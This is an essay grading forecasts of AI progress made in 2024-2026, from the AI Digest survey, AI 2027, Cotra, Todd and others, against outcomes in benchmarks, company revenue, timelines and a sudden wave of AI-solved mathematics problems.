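In December 2024 the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, began asking people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most of the 421 respondents came through the site's newsletter and its posts on X. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results, half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

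| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning projects (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, programming problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, tasks from hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple jobs on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics with checkable answers | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
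| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% soon after the survey opened. The organisers updated some of the starting figures several weeks later, so not everyone began from the same numbers. The forecasts were still good on RE-Bench and FrontierMath and fairly close on two of the other three tests. Some people whose Cybench forecasts were too low had not extended the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny.

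Most forecasters seem to have extended the revenue trend, and their forecasts were too low. Many assumed that revenue would grow two- to threefold a year, but growth rose to 4.75-fold. The survey's starting figure was also out of date, because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Most of the error still came from the growth rate, since tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

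Some respondents expected job losses and safety worries to make AI a leading public concern. The poll records only the problem each person considers most important, so someone who worries about AI but worries more about prices does not count toward AI's total.

Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less data that was good enough to extrapolate. AI companies publish test scores with nearly every new model, whereas the effects also depend on what customers buy and what else is in the news. But part of the difference comes from the scale. A percentage can't go above 100, so a forecast of 62% can be at most 38 points too low. Converting the scores to odds removes this limit. The Cybench forecast was then too low by a factor of 2.8, a bigger miss than the factor of 1.9 on revenue. The SWE-Bench Verified and OSWorld forecasts were off by factors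 of 1.7 and 1.8, and the forecast of public concern by 3.2. Only two of the questions were about effects, so these results are modest evidence that tests are easier to predict.

The survey also covered OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance that the rating for models' ability to act independently would do the same. Both did. Respondents gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, but it did, mainly because models could help non-experts more than respondents had expected.

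### AI 2027 and its authors' changing dates

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over programming at the leading company and then develops into superintelligence during 2027. The scenario included enough numbers for 2025 to check, and the group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated how fast events had moved compared with it. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion at publication, and the scenario had the leading company reaching $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI reached that value in October, so the increase took six months instead of about two, roughly a third of the predicted pace.

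Across all the quantitative predictions, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. The group averaged categories, such as computing power and revenue, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%.

The scenario's specific predictions were of mixed accuracy. In the scenario, the best SWE-Bench Verified score reached 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a central path in the group's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of its originally published curve, which contained an error. The group had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but later put the lead at two months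 at most.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, AI would go from automated programming in late 2027 to superintelligence in mid-2029. The group moved those dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expected spending on computing power to grow more slowly. Its members' own median dates for the full automation of coding were later, with Kokotajlo's in 2029 and Lifland's in the early 2030s. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reported the revised forecast for superintelligence as about 2034.

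The dates then moved earlier. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They also started using revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers in their forecasts, because nobody knows what time horizon would be enough to replace a company's programmers. By November the whole group was back at 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, and gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

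Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. They acknowledge that in August even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Either the model or the METR estimate was wrong, and METR itself would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up as small as 1.3. Lifland and colleagues chose to revise the model. Their forecast had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s and back in about 18 months, so a reader who took any one of those dates as settled would have been misled.

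The scenario also forecast that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year that month. But in a central path of the 2025 model, AI could complete programming tasks that take about three working weeks, with 80% reliability, by the end of 2026. METR's measure was about three hours in April, and it would have had to double every seven weeks to reach that length by the end of the year.

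### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, forecast that the best AI would have a 50% time horizon of 24 hours on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. The record was then about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours, and she added a few more because progress might have sped up. She gave a 60% probability that the result would fall between 15 and 40 hours.

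About five weeks later, METR measured a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her forecast already looked much too conservative, and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December. METR's tasks are too short to test that guess.

She had also made ten forecasts, two in each of five areas. One was for an easier task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing during 2026, and the other was for a harder task with a 20% chance. In August she graded the forecasts on Planned Obsolescence, and two AI models did much of the checking.

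| Area | Easier task (80%) | August | Harder task (20%) | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a strong player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's party for about 20 | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Very close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not done |
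| Game design | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make an excellent text game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper for a top journal | Done in spirit |

Her probabilities add up to five expected successes for the year. At an even rate, there would have been about three by mid-August, and there were roughly four. That crude check is consistent with her own view that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. But she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

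Cotra judged that AI was well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics and roughly on schedule in logistics and video. The most informative failure is in planning a wedding from start to finish. Companies would gladly sell this service, and she thinks she would have heard of the first wedding an AI planned this way. She expects unreliability and poor judgement to cause real trouble in a project of that size.

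### Superforecasters and experts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel on AI that includes superforecasters, specialists and members of the public. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines, joined the panel in August 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares the panel's forecasts, including his own, with events up to October 2026.

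Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Most of the panel expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Todd was more optimistic than most about FrontierMath, forecasting a score of 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above the average, but a model had scored 53% by the end of 2025.

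According to Todd, superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI specialists did somewhat better. The superforecasters had good records of forecasting politics, where most things change slowly. Todd says he made his own errors partly because in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also measured gains in test scores in percentage points, so he treated a rise from 2% to 4% as much smaller than one from 10% to 20%, though the two are equal steps on a steady exponential.

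Cautious forecasts were more accurate about the economy. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. AI assisted 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, only a little above the typical forecast of 4%.

Company leaders were the main group to predict faster progress than occurred. Elon Musk had said that chatbots would become smarter than humans in 2025, Altman that fully autonomous AI would join the workforce that year, and Amodei, of Anthropic, that AI would be writing 90% of code by the end of the year. None of this had happened by January 2026, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026). Todd thinks it would have worked well to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

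People who extend trends also did well at predicting AI's forecasting ability. They had long expected AI to overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled humans on its benchmark, as Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports.

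### Schrittwieser's extrapolation and the plateau forecasts

In September 2025, Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, published the essay *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. In it he extended the trends in METR's time horizons and in the results of GDPval, an OpenAI test in which professionals compare an AI's work with a human expert's. He predicted that models would work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, and that at least one would match experts across many industries before the end of that year.

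When Schrittwieser made his forecast, GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2.3 hours, so reaching eight hours would take 1.8 doublings. The horizon would get there in March 2026 if it doubled every four months, and in late August if it doubled every seven. METR's estimate for the best model passed eight hours in February, and by May even the bottom of its range was above that. Schrittwieser was right, and slightly too cautious, if completing a task half the time counts as being able to do it. He was wrong if a model has to succeed 80% of the time, since the horizon at that success rate was still only about three hours in April.

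Whether his forecast about experts was right also depends on the test. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 equalled or beat professionals in about 71% of GDPval comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, freelancers still did better than the best model on most projects in November 2026.

The plateau forecasts of 2025 are harder to grade because few included a number or a date. Newport, for example, wrote only that AI might not get much better for a while. If that meant a year, he was wrong about programming and mathematics. The logistic curve that Ge and his co-authors fitted had a definite ceiling, which a new model soon exceeded.

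A writer for The Argument who reviewed people's AI predictions for 2025 was struck by how badly those based on feelings had done, such as the prediction that AI would have no economic impact because the forecaster hated it. Narayanan and Kapoor's kind of scepticism has done better, since they expected capabilities to keep improving while the economy changed slowly. After GPT-5, Lambert expected steady progress for 6 to 18 months, which was also right about the direction, although progress was faster than "steady" suggests.

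### The jump in mathematics

Hardly anyone expected AI to solve a famous mathematics problem as early as it did. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers were asked in a survey when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous unsolved questions that each carry a $1 million reward. Their median answer, according to Todd, was about 2054. OpenAI's agents solved one of the seven, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Todd had estimated a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. One of the few who predicted it was Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, whose forecast Marcus had called "pure fantasy".

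Expectations were still modest early in 2026. When Epoch AI asked the mathematician Daniel Litt for the hardest problem that AI could solve, he said a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for schoolchildren, was a good baseline. In late July people announced that AI had helped to refute two conjectures, one of them 153 years old, and on 1 August OpenAI published ten results on long-standing problems. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, the computing for all ten would have cost a customer about $2,000.

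On 6 October OpenAI released 372 more results from about 4,000 problems it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) quotes Tim Santens, who had thought one of the results, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, was "complete science fiction". On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, resolved the Riemann hypothesis itself, working with Claude.

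djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months. That was more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. An earlier study, AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, had found that a notable conjecture has a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half remain open after a century. At that rate, six months should settle about one in 300, or 0.35 of a list of 100. The actual number was some 90 times as high. The two lists differ, but not by enough to account for a gap of that size.

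Some of the data available in 2025 did point towards rapid progress. The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 40.7% that year, a 34-fold increase in the odds of solving a problem. Another increase of that size would have taken the score to 96% at the end of 2026, close to what happened. But the forecast depended heavily on the starting point, since starting the trend from o3's 24% gives only 60%. More importantly, FrontierMath problems have known answers. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving such problems and having new ideas, and no graph in 2025 showed how large that gap was.

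Extending the trend in time horizons gave a later date. Cotra suggests that a mathematician struggling with one conjecture for a year is perhaps a real example of a year-long task. Extending METR's trend from GPT-5 to 2,000 hours, about a working year, gives late 2028 if the doubling time is four months and spring 2031 if it is seven. METR's trend is based mostly on software tasks, which may be why it was such a poor guide.

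The number of solved problems stayed close to zero until it reached the hundreds, so forecasters had no trend to extend. If a model has a 0.01% chance of solving a typical open problem and a company gives it 4,000 of them, it will probably solve none. At 0.1% it would solve about four, and at 9.3% about 372. The underlying ability may improve fairly smoothly even when the published results seem sudden. To see that improvement, forecasters would have needed records of failed attempts on open problems, and there was little reason to publish those.

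Forecasts adjusted slowly even after the first wave. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who observed that one week before the proof, forecasters still expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unproven until 2035.

### What a short record can show

These results justify some trust in trend extrapolation over a year or so. It predicted test scores better than assuming that progress was about to slow, and the larger errors mostly came from trends that sped up. But nearly all the graded forecasts are about 2025 and 2026, two years of fast growth, when a method that assumes continued growth will look good.

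There are also fewer independent tests than questions. Epoch AI notes that models' scores on the survey's five benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because they reflect the same underlying ability. If so, a forecaster who correctly guessed how fast that ability would grow would do well on all five. Cotra, Todd and the AI Futures Project were also largely predicting the same thing during the same months, often with the same METR data, so their successes and mistakes provide less evidence than if they had made forecasts about unrelated subjects.

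The forecasters also chose to take part, and people who read a newsletter about AI and fill in a survey probably expect more from AI than others do. Their record may therefore be weak evidence of how a typical economist or engineer would have done. People are also more likely to publish a review of their own forecasts if it reflects well on them, although Todd and Cotra both published reviews that reported many of their mistakes.

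The survey contains direct evidence that accuracy on short-range forecasts doesn't show which long-range view is best. People who expected machines to surpass humans at everything by 2030 made more aggressive forecasts for 2025 than people who expected it later, yet the two groups scored about equally well. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Some people who expect this to happen much later also expect test scores to rise quickly but doubt that the tests measure what matters, so no result on those tests would prove them wrong.

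Longer records are rare. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year story of AI up to 2026, which he reviews in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. For 2022 he had imagined "bureaucracies" of AI systems, which resemble the software that now organises agents, though he also discusses events he predicted that didn't happen. The forecast is impressive for a five-year span, but readers know about it largely because it did well, and nobody has collected and compared the stories other people wrote in 2021.

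AI forecasters can't yet fill this gap. They have done well on questions that resolve soon, such as who will win an election. But according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will follow if something else happens first. Forecasts of AI's long-run effects are mostly conditional.

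### Current long-range forecasts

Forecasters who have seen the same two years of evidence still disagree by decades. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. Lifland and his colleagues give a similar event up to a 65% chance before 2028.

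The institute polled its panel in April and May, before the summer's mathematics results. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his forecast partly because of those results. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later, in a debate on Patel's podcast, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

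Advances in AI test scores, time horizons and revenue have arrived in about half the time that superforecasters expected. If the panel's dates were corrected for this, its 21 years would become ten or eleven, and 2047 would become about 2037. But the same forecasters were about right to expect little change in GDP and employment, and replacing every office profession depends on those slower changes as well as on what AI can do.
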